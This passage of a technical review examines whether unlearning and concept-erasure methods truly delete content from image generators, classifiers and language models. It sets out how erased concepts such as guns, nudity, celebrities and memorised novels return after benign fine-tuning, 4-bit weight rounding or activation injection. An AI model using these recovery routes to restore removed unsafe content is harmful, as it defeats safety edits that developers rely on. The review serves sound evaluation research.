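In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog, as someone might to generate pictures of a pet. They then gave the models ordinary prompts, such as "A revolver displayed in a museum", and used CLIP to decide whether each picture showed a gun.

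Li and colleagues repeated the test with three kinds of fine-tuning: DreamBooth, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and Custom Diffusion (which changes only selected weights). The table shows how often guns appeared. Co-Erasing uses pictures of the concept as well as its name, ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases, and SHACE is their method.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
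|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| FMN | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The results for ESD and Co-Erasing are good evidence of suppression, but UCE's rise from 8% to 10% is not. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 pictures per test. If that was the number, UCE produced just one more picture of a gun than before. Even the larger increases don't show how much of the concept survived, because Li and colleagues give no rate for the unedited model.

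Other measures gave mixed results. With one kind of adversarial prompt, DreamBooth raised ESD's rate from 20% to 51% and Co-Erasing's from 10% to 48%, but with another kind, ESD's rate fell from 47% to 24%. The results also depend on what was erased. After DreamBooth, ESD's rate for Van Gogh's style rose only from 2% to 8%, much less than for guns, but for FMN and SPM the style came back more than guns did. For nudity, UCE's rate rose from 28% to 54%, but the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so some of these pictures may not have shown nudity.

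### Attention heads that stay the same

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads. Each attention layer runs several attention computations in parallel, and each of these is a head with its own queries, keys and values. To find out which heads fine-tuning tends to leave alone, they trained the unedited model on five harmless subjects: a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower. They recorded the eight main directions in which each head's output varied, before and during training, and calculated

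similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

where U₀ holds the original directions and U the later ones. The result is 1 if the head still uses the same directions and 0 if the new ones are all at right angles to the old. A head counted as stable if its similarity stayed high and the size of its output changed little.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had undergone erasure. Afterwards, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads were closer to those of the unedited model than the outputs of other heads were. They conclude that fine-tuning pulls these heads back towards their original state, which would undo any part of the erasure that depends on them. But the comparison includes only distances after fine-tuning, so the stable heads may already have been closer before it.

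SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, which forces the edit into other weights. The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues froze different heads and then ran DreamBooth on the dog.

| Heads frozen during erasure | Guns, plain prompts, before | Guns, plain prompts, after | Guns, adversarial prompts, before | Guns, adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
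| 20 most stable | 4% | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 50 most stable | 6% | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

Freezing heads clearly helps, but on plain prompts 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable, protected the erasure as well as the most stable ones. The stable heads did better on adversarial prompts, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that stability explains why guns return. Restricting the edit seems to make it last, but the paper doesn't establish why.

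The remedy also works under other conditions. SHACE's rate was 4% after fine-tuning on a person or a vase, which Li and colleagues had not used to choose the heads, and 8% after 600 steps on the dog. Freezing the stable heads during ESD reduced ESD's rate after DreamBooth from 24% to 10%.

SHACE still does not delete the concept. It works by leaving 30 heads unchanged from the original model, so anything those heads contributed to drawing a gun is still there. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone retrains the model on that concept.

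### Celebrities, golf balls and Van Gogh

Researchers had already seen erased concepts return after fine-tuning on other material. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this "concept resurgence". They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concepts.

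| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

These increases are much larger than those in the experiment with the dog, but the training pictures were also much closer to what had been erased. This hardly weakens the conclusion for celebrities, because nobody can work out Andrew Garfield's face from portraits of other actors. A model that draws him again must have kept his face and its link to his name. The evidence from objects is less clear, because a model could learn something about cars from pictures of other vehicles.

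After fine-tuning, some models also produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane. A developer who tested only prompts that name the erased concept would miss this.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, based on a diffusion model with a single layer of weights and no nonlinear steps. Suppose the erased concept occupies certain directions in the model's output, and P picks out the part of a training update that lies along them. They prove that

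‖P(gradient)‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ

where γ measures how far the directions of the new training overlap with those of the concept, and α is close to 1 when the picture has little noise in it. If γ is above zero, training on the new pictures must change the model along the concept's directions.

However, the proof assumes that erasure has set the model's output along those directions to zero. Such a model has nothing left to recover, and a model that never learned the concept would receive the same update. The theorem describes how training can add new content where the old content was erased, which doesn't explain how a particular actor's face comes back.

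A shared shift, like the one that hid old facts in language models, seems a better explanation. If erasure pushes all 100 names away from portraits in a similar way, training on other celebrities' portraits could correct the push for all of them. The more celebrities or objects ESD erased at once, the more of them returned, which fits this idea, but the other six methods showed no such pattern.

UCE's results barely changed in either test. UCE redirects a celebrity's name to a general term such as "a celebrity", and fine-tuning on pictures of other people does little to change that. But textual inversion brought back UCE's erased objects more often than any other method's. The model could still draw them, but fine-tuning on other things hadn't reconnected that ability to the words. A concept that this fine-tuning doesn't bring back may therefore be just as intact as one that it does.

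George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts could return even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. Their main procedure trained each edited model on ten other concepts in turn, using 50 generated pictures of each. For a model with golf balls erased, the concepts ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. A classifier removed any training picture that contained a golf ball.

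According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the unedited model drew a recognisable golf ball 98% of the time. Erasure with ESD-u reduced this to zero, and fine-tuning on the ten concepts raised it to 54%. Fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to 46% after erasure with SalUn, and from 1% to 11% after erasure with UCE. The screening makes it unlikely that the model learned golf balls from the new pictures, although it may have learned something about small white balls from baseball and tennis.

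Screening is less convincing for a style. The ten concepts for Van Gogh included impressionism, neo-impressionism and expressionism. A classifier can reject a picture that looks like a Van Gogh and still let through one with thick brushstrokes and vivid colour. With ESD-u, Van Gogh's style rose from 8% to 44%, compared with a rise from 2% to 8% after Li and colleagues trained an ESD model on a dog. The related styles may have taught the ESD-u model part of what it had lost. But that model also had far more training, with each of 500 pictures shown eight times, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the styles or the extra training caused the larger rise.

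### Retained data and a retrained reference

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) dealt with overlap by giving the same extra training to a retrained reference model. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 airplane photographs as the forget set.

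A classifier will correctly label a typical picture of an airplane even if it wasn't trained on that picture, because it was trained on thousands like it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose photographs of unusual airplanes, which a model tends to label correctly only if it was trained on them. The retrained reference labelled slightly under half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these pictures down to about the same level. One was SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from its original predictions on the forget set and match them on the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for ten passes through the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random relabelling and a method that pushes internal representations away from their original values. The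 retrained reference stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

This is stronger evidence than any result from image generators. The retain set included thousands of other airplanes, so it overlapped with what the models had to forget. But if those airplanes could have taught a model to recognise the unusual ones, the retrained reference would have improved too, so the roughly 50-point gap must come from the original training on the forgotten pictures.

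A common privacy test had missed this. The test uses a model's errors to predict whether a picture was in its training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained reference, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pictures from the same classes that were not in its training data, instead of on the retain set, fewer of the forgotten airplanes came back. Fine-tuning on the original training data seems to move the weights back towards their state before the erasure more precisely than new data of the same kind does.

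### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the methods failed because they had hardly changed the model's weights. They measured the change as the L2 distance between the weights before and after unlearning, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. SCRUB and random relabelling had changed the weights only slightly, and methods that changed them more generally resisted the fine-tuning better.

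They also mixed the original model's weights in different proportions with those of the retrained reference and, separately, with those of the model unlearned with SCRUB. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained reference and then recovered, so those two models had arrived at different solutions. It did not collapse between the original and the SCRUB model, so SCRUB appears to have made a small adjustment to the original solution, which a little more training on the retain set could reverse.

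If distance protects against recovery, one can ask for it directly. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Dist Reg trains the model to minimise

(error on the retain set) − λ‖w − w₀‖

where w₀ is the original set of weights, w is the current one and λ sets how strongly the training rewards distance. A still simpler method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Neither method targets the forgotten pictures. They damage or displace the whole model and rebuild only what the retain set supports, so they work like a cheap version of retraining from scratch.

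Weight Distortion was effective even after a single pass through the data. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was 43.5%, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 61.1%. After 100 passes, fine-tuning raised it from 45.8% to 58.6%. These results are far better than SCRUB's, but accuracy was still higher than the retrained reference's, so the forgotten pictures probably still had some influence.

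The methods that best resisted recovery were generally the least accurate on new pictures. Weight Distortion scored 89.6% after the final fine-tuning, while a lightly altered model scored nearly 94%. Weight Dist Reg also failed on a network with about twice as many weights, which Siddiqui and colleagues attribute to reusing the settings from the smaller one.

Distance from the original weights can't by itself measure deletion. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten moves the model a long way without changing any of its outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments show that distance helps when combined with training on the retain set, but not that a model far from its starting point has lost what it had learned.

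### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights is the least informative change one can make to it. This is called quantization, and developers routinely use it to make language models smaller and cheaper to run. Each weight normally takes up 16 or 32 bits, and rounding it to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values.

Simple rounding is the most direct test in this section of whether an unlearned model still contains the forgotten text. It uses no text and no training, so the rounded weights depend only on the unlearned model's weights. If forgotten text comes back after rounding, the unlearned model must have contained it.

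In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They scored how closely a model's continuation of a passage matched the real text, from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the novels. Most of the unlearning methods included a constraint to protect other abilities, either by penalising changes in the model's outputs on the retain set or by continuing to train on that set.

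| Model | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, output penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, output penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before rounding the weights, gradient ascent with an output penalty appeared to match retraining closely. Rounding then restored most of the text, but the retrained reference model did not change. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with constraints, models retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Rounding did not reverse the forgetting when gradient ascent was used alone, but that method had also reduced to zero the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep.

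A small example shows how rounding can cancel an edit. The rule is

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest weight)/2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the gap between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two weights round to 0.31875 and 0.3375, so the change survives. Zhang and colleagues found accordingly that rounding to 8 bits made little difference. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, and notes that a change smaller than half of Δ has a significant chance of vanishing.

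Rounding enlarges some small changes instead of removing them, though. A weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 jumps from 0.3 to 0.4 when rounded, five times the intended change. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, a change of 0.02 disappears from about 80% of them and becomes 0.1 in the other 20%, so the average change is still 0.02. The explanation therefore holds only if a few scattered jumps can't have the same effect as many small, coordinated changes. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that they usually can't.

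The proposed remedy was to make larger changes by using a higher learning rate on only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. Gradient ascent with an output penalty then scored 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. Another version, with retain-set training, kept its score at zero but lost nearly all its ability to answer a set of trivia questions. Larger changes survive rounding whether they remove the text or only block it, so passing the test doesn't show whether the text was deleted or just suppressed more robustly.

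Later methods have done better. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering a model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat damaged the model's general abilities. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gave mixed results at 4 bits. For the novels, rounding didn't raise either measure of memory. For the news articles, the score for reproducing text rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for answering questions rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Much of that 28.8 could come from general knowledge, since Zhang and colleagues' retrained reference scored 36.0 after rounding on the same benchmark.

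Rounding can also miss content that other tests find. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their classifiers to various precisions, and the forgotten airplanes did not come back at any precision that left the models working. Fine-tuning on the retain set had restored nearly all of them in the model unlearned with SCRUB. The researchers suggest that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because an edit spreads over many more weights and changes each one less. But in the language model Yi-6B, brief fine-tuning restored the forgotten material and lower precision did not.

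## Tests that look for the concept inside the network

Tests with prompts, retraining or altered weights all check what the model produces. A model could pass all of them and still hold the erased content in its activations, just as the amnesic mice still had a fear memory that showed only when light activated their engram cells. Researchers can read every activation in a network, so they can look for the content there, but it is harder to tell whether what they find is a memory and whether the network can use it.

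### Reading a class from the activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it and records the activations at one layer. Each example gives a list of numbers, h, and the probe computes

w·h + b

A linear probe multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get a score. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, so that the score is, for example, positive for pictures of airplanes and negative for other pictures. With ten classes, the probe computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. If it usually picks the right class, the layer contains information about that class that a weighted sum can detect.

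*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used probes to test small image classifiers that had to forget all the airplanes in CIFAR-10. A probe on the original model identified 98.2% of the airplanes. After unlearning with the Amnesiac method, the model itself never recognised an airplane, but a probe on its activations still identified 74.7%.

A probe also identified 45.1% of the airplanes when applied to a model retrained without them, so most of that 74.7% is not evidence of memory. The retrained model had learned features for birds, ships and trucks, and the probe, which did train on labelled airplanes, could combine them. Measured against this model, Amnesiac left about 30 points of readable information behind, rather than the 65 points it appears to have left when compared with guessing among ten classes. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed Siddiqui and colleagues' fine-tuning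 test, the probe scored 46.0%, almost the same as for the retrained model.

### Comparing whole representations

Unlike a probe, which tests for one thing at a time, centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares everything that two networks compute at a layer. Separately trained networks rarely use the same neuron for the same purpose, so CKA compares which pictures each network represents as similar, rather than comparing individual neurons.

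Let X hold the first network's activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, after subtracting every column's average. Let Y hold the second network's activations for the same pictures. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is a table with one entry for each pair of pictures. An entry is high when the first network represents the two pictures similarly. YYᵀ is the same table for the second network. The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by the overall size of each table. The result is 1 if the networks have the same pattern of similarities and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

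It might seem unnecessary to compare representations when two models already give the same answers. Yong and colleagues prove that it isn't. A classifier's last layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix W to get a score for each class. If h has 512 numbers and there are only ten classes, many changes to h have no effect on the scores. Take one such change, z, for which Wz = 0, and add it to a retrained model's representation of every forgotten picture. Since

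W(h + z) = Wh

the altered model gives exactly the same outputs as the retrained one, but a linear probe that looks along z can tell the two apart.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist. The model's shift marks a picture as forgotten, much like the separate cluster that Ren and colleagues found for forgotten authors. It contains no other information about the picture. CKA calculated on the forgotten pictures alone would miss the shift, because subtracting the averages removes any shift that all the pictures share.

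Yong and colleagues trained ten models without airplanes, each from a different random seed, to measure how much properly retrained models differ from one another. They then compared other models with these ten. The table shows the average CKA on pictures of airplanes, the probe results, and the results of a relearning test. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, POUR-D targets the representation directly, and UNSIR damages the model with artificial noise before repairing it. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.

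| Model | Airplanes recognised | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Epochs to relearn airplanes | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% | — | — |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 | 0% |
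| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% | Never | — |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.017 | 54.2% | — | — |

Agreement between retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, and none of the unlearned models came close to that range.

### Residue or damage

A low CKA score can mean that a model has kept too much or that unlearning has damaged it. The original model's score helps to separate the two. That model holds everything it learned about airplanes and scores 0.580, so a method that only removed part of this knowledge should score between 0.580 and 0.800, as SSD and POUR-D do. SCRUB and Amnesiac score lower than the original, which leftover knowledge alone can't explain, so they must have introduced other differences. UNSIR clearly damaged its model, which recognised only 27.6% of pictures from the other classes.

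Yong and colleagues also compared the direction in which each method moved the model's average representation of airplanes with the direction in which retraining moved it. The cosine between the two was 0.956 for another retrained model, 0.925 for SCRUB, 0.884 for SSD and 0.767 for Amnesiac. On the other classes, SCRUB and SSD moved the representations partly in the opposite direction to retraining (−0.280 and −0.336), and SCRUB moved them more than four times as far. This suggests side effects, although the retrained models themselves agreed only moderately on a direction here (0.543).

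Another measure splits each representation into the part along the retraining arrow and the rest, and calculates CKA for each. In the original model, the mismatch lies mainly along the arrow, as expected of a model that has not made that change. POUR-D shows the same pattern, which suggests that traces of the concept remain. Both parts match badly in Amnesiac and UNSIR, which suggests damage. SSD and SCRUB fall in between.

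The relearning test trained each model on five pictures of airplanes and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of new ones. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD's model took 25 to 35, a savings of roughly 0.35, and POUR-D's took about 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. Both had therefore kept something that helped them relearn the class. POUR-D relearned faster than SSD despite its higher CKA, so a closer match to retraining didn't make the class harder to recover.

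SCRUB's relearning speed is misleading. By the time its model recognised airplanes again, it got every other class wrong, presumably because it was labelling everything an airplane. Amnesiac's result is the most puzzling, because a probe could detect airplanes in its activations more easily than in SSD's, yet the model never relearned them. Either the information the probe detected didn't help with relearning, or the damage to the model interfered.

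These experiments cover whole classes in image classifiers, where it is clear which pictures to leave out when training the reference models.

### Residues in language models

Retraining a large language model is very expensive, so researchers often look for traces of the erased concept, try to remove them, and check whether the concept becomes harder to relearn. They have found possible traces in several parts of the network.

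One is the hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper on inferring erased facts. They begin with a stronger version of the proof above. Suppose that the shift the output layer ignores is not the same for every input but depends on the answer. The hidden state then contains the answer itself. The information that reaches the output is at most

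ε² Var(μ)

where μ is how far the hidden state moves for each answer and ε measures how much the output layer responds to movement in that direction. The information in the hidden state is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ) measures how spread out those positions are and τ² is the amount of noise. The second expression doesn't contain ε. Unlearning could therefore set ε to zero and silence the output without removing anything from the layers below.

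To test whether an unlearned model still holds the answers internally, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate copy of the output layer to write answers from each layer's activations. They trained these generative probes on 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget and tested them on the rest. One question asked when Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005. On questions about news articles, the probes in the final layers scored higher than the models themselves for every unlearning method tested.

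They then used a method they call PARS to train a model to defeat such probes. After brief relearning, the model scored 26.8 for reproducing news articles, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. Both had scored below 1 beforehand. The paper describes this as a 61% reduction, but 26.8 is 35% lower than 41.3. PARS showed no such benefit with invented authors, where both it and NPO reached 20.4 after relearning.

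An erased concept may also remain in the token embeddings, which a language model looks up before its first layer runs. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that the main erasure methods don't change these embeddings. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share. If "Hogwarts" and "wand" share a feature that rarely occurs in ordinary text, EMBER subtracts it from both.

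This edit alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Adding random noise of the same size to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%, so the effect depended on the particular feature. EMBER also made relearning less effective. Accuracy after RMU was about 23% with or without EMBER, but fine-tuning on paragraphs about the concept raised it to 70% without EMBER and 47% with it. For another method, CRISP, accuracy after relearning was 76% without EMBER and 52% with it.

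Suslik and colleagues conclude that embeddings store part of the knowledge. They may well be right, but damaging a word's embedding also makes the word harder for the later layers to recognise, both in the relearning text and in the test questions. Restoring the original embeddings after erasure would be a useful check. If accuracy jumped, the later layers must have kept much of the knowledge.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for traces of a particular person. They average a model's activations over prompts about that person and subtract the average for prompts about other people and things. The difference is the person's activation signature, which their method trains the model to suppress. To measure what remains, they add up the probabilities the model gives to up to ten words associated with the person over the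 first ten steps of an answer, then divide by the same total for the unedited model.

Two models that rarely named the person scored very differently on this measure. Qwen 8B named the person in 3.33% of its answers and scored 11.03, while Qwen 14B did so in 0.52% and scored 0.035. Mahmood and colleagues interpret the first result as hidden knowledge and the second as a weakened internal trace. But the measure uses the model's output probabilities, so it is a more sensitive test of output and doesn't directly examine the network's internals. Also, an untouched memory should score about 1, so a score of 11 suggests that unlearning made the associated words more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, indirect questions recovered information about the person 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. Those questions involved no retraining, so they don't show whether relearning became slower.

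### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, come closest to testing the suppression hypothesis directly. They ask whether unlearning weakens the neurons that support an answer or recruits other neurons to oppose it. For a neuron with activation h, and an answer to which the model gives probability P, they calculate

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

The second factor is how quickly P changes as h changes. The product estimates how much P would fall if the neuron's activation dropped to zero. It is positive for a neuron that supports the answer and negative for one that opposes it. If unlearning erased a fact, positive influence should shrink. The tested methods generally increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence, which is what suppression would look like.

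They then added a penalty that stops negative influence from growing. In Llama 3.2 3B, they unlearned roughly 33 facts about celebrities, retrained the model on a tenth of them and tested it on the rest. After unlearning with ordinary gradient ascent plus training on a retain set, retraining raised accuracy from zero to 48.1%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 14.8%. When they retrained on unrelated instructions instead, accuracy was 33.3% without the penalty and 13.3% with it.

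These percentages are hard to interpret because each question had three options, so guessing gives 33%. Accuracy started at zero only because Yang and colleagues left out the facts that the unlearned model still got right. A model with no knowledge of the remaining facts could score well above zero if retraining changed its guesses. The 48.1% is only about 15 points above chance, and the 14.8% mostly reflects the model repeating its earlier wrong answers. Models unlearned with some other methods recovered to around 70%, which is much stronger evidence that facts survived. On invented authors, the penalty reduced recovery from 45.4 to 31.8 on a scale that compares wording, but it made no difference after retraining on unrelated instructions.

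Another of their results may be more informative. They read answers from the middle layers by passing the activations straight to the model's output vocabulary, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one. A model with no information about the answer would give the correct one the higher probability half the time. The model without the penalty did so only about 20% of the time in some layers. For the rate to be so far below half, the model must hold some information about which answer is right. With the penalty, the rate was close to half.

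That information may not be the original memory, though. The unlearning procedure trains the model on the correct answers to make them unlikely, so it could teach even a model that never knew the facts which answers to avoid. Running the same procedure on such a model would show how much of the effect comes from unlearning itself.

### Readable information and used information

Finding information in a layer doesn't show that the network uses it, because later layers may ignore the direction that a probe reads, as in the proof where the output layer ignores z. Readable information is already a failure for someone who wants no trace of a medical record left in the model, but someone who wants to know whether a model could produce a Van Gogh-style picture needs to know whether some change of input, activation or weights lets the model use that information to make one.

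A probe can also learn the answers from its training questions instead of reading them from the network. The probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on the news questions were full output layers with about 130 million weights, far more than a linear probe that separates ten classes has. Testing on new questions helps only if they are unrelated to the training questions. The study's 400 questions about invented authors covered only 20 people, so training questions about one author could help a probe answer test questions about the same author.

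A control task can measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own training. The researcher assigns each author a random birthplace, trains the same kind of probe to report it, and tests the probe on new questions about the same authors. The network never learned these birthplaces, so any success comes from the probe. A model that never had the forgotten data is an even better control, as the 45.1% for retrained classifiers showed. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison for their probes. The comparison matters because Zhang and colleagues' retrained reference model could answer some of the news questions without having seen the articles.

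A probe can also miss a concept that is still in the network. RMU had resisted linear probes on hazardous biology, but the generative probes recovered more from it than from NPO. A network might store a yes-or-no concept as a number that is randomly +1 or −1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The number averages 0 in both cases, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it, even though squaring it would reveal every time whether the concept is present.

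### What a guarantee against linear probes covers

It is possible to guarantee that linear probes will fail. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derived a formula that removes a concept from a set of activations while changing them as little as possible. Let Z be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The edited activations must satisfy

Cov(edited h, Z) = 0

so that every activation has the same average with the concept as without it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the edit as

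edited h = h − Σ^½ P Σ^(−½) (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ describes how the activations vary together. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the one direction in which the two groups' averages differ. The last step undoes the scaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h. If the activations already average zero and vary equally and independently, LEACE simply removes the part of h that lies along that direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering generative models away from a concept is this special case.

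After the edit, no linear probe trained in the usual way can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activations. This guarantee is exact, but for a yes-or-no concept the edit removes only one direction out of hundreds or thousands. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which could still detect the concept in the example with +1 and −1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score may still rank examples with the concept above those without it more often than chance.

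The guarantee also applies only to the edited layer. Earlier layers keep their original weights and still compute the concept. Using LEACE to remove Van Gogh's style halfway through an image model would therefore be suppression by the definitions used here, even if every linear probe after that point failed.

Similarly, training an edit against a probe protects against that kind of probe, but a different kind may still recover the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training an edit to prevent this. PARS does much the same with more powerful probes.

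### Changing the activations

A causal intervention means changing something inside the network and observing what happens to the output. This directly tests whether the network uses what was changed. If removing the direction that a probe reads doesn't change the output, the network wasn't relying on that direction. Swapping layers, as in the speech experiment, is another intervention. Without an intervention, an internal difference is easy to mistake for an explanation, as happened with the stable attention heads in the experiment with guns.

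The most informative test would switch off whatever unlearning added, because doing so gives the model no information about the erased content. An and colleagues did something similar in rats when they killed inhibitory cells after one extinction session, and the fear came back. In Yang and colleagues' models, the equivalent would be to set the opposing neurons to zero and see whether the right answers return. Yang and colleagues instead inferred the neurons' role from the influence formula and from retraining, and they acknowledge that their analysis depends on one method of measuring influence.

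Shi and colleagues intervened in image models using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and picked out a few dozen features whose response to "cat" was weaker in the edited model. While the edited model generated new scenes, they raised those features by amounts taken from the original model. As a control, they raised the same number of randomly chosen features.

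The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which layers to change. Each figure comes from the one that worked better on the test prompts, so the rates are somewhat optimistic. With random features, the rate never exceeded 6% for these concepts and methods.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% |
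| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The random control shows that injecting an arbitrary signal doesn't produce cats. But the signal that did produce them came from the original model, so the edited model need not have stored it. The mouse experiments avoided this problem, because the light that activates the cells carries no information about the feared chamber. The cat pictures do show that the layers after the injection could still turn the signal into a recognisable cat. The lower rate for ESD-u fits this, because ESD-u changes weights outside the text pathway, and those layers may need those weights. The detector also counted some pictures that contained only a texture or a part of the concept.

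A failed injection is just as hard to interpret, because the concept may still be in the network. Van Gogh's style almost never came back, and even after UCE it returned in only 15% of pictures. UCE changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, so whatever the rest of the network had encoded about his style was still there, and the injection probably failed to reach it.

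## Methods designed to delete, and how they fare on the same tests

We could learn more from a failed attempt to bring back Van Gogh's style if we knew how a model behaves when the content is absent. Some researchers have built such models, either by keeping the material out of training or by arranging the weights so they can remove it later. A test can't detect deletion if these models respond to it the same way as models that went through ordinary erasure, but any difference in their responses shows what ordinary erasure leaves behind.

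### Leaving the material out of training

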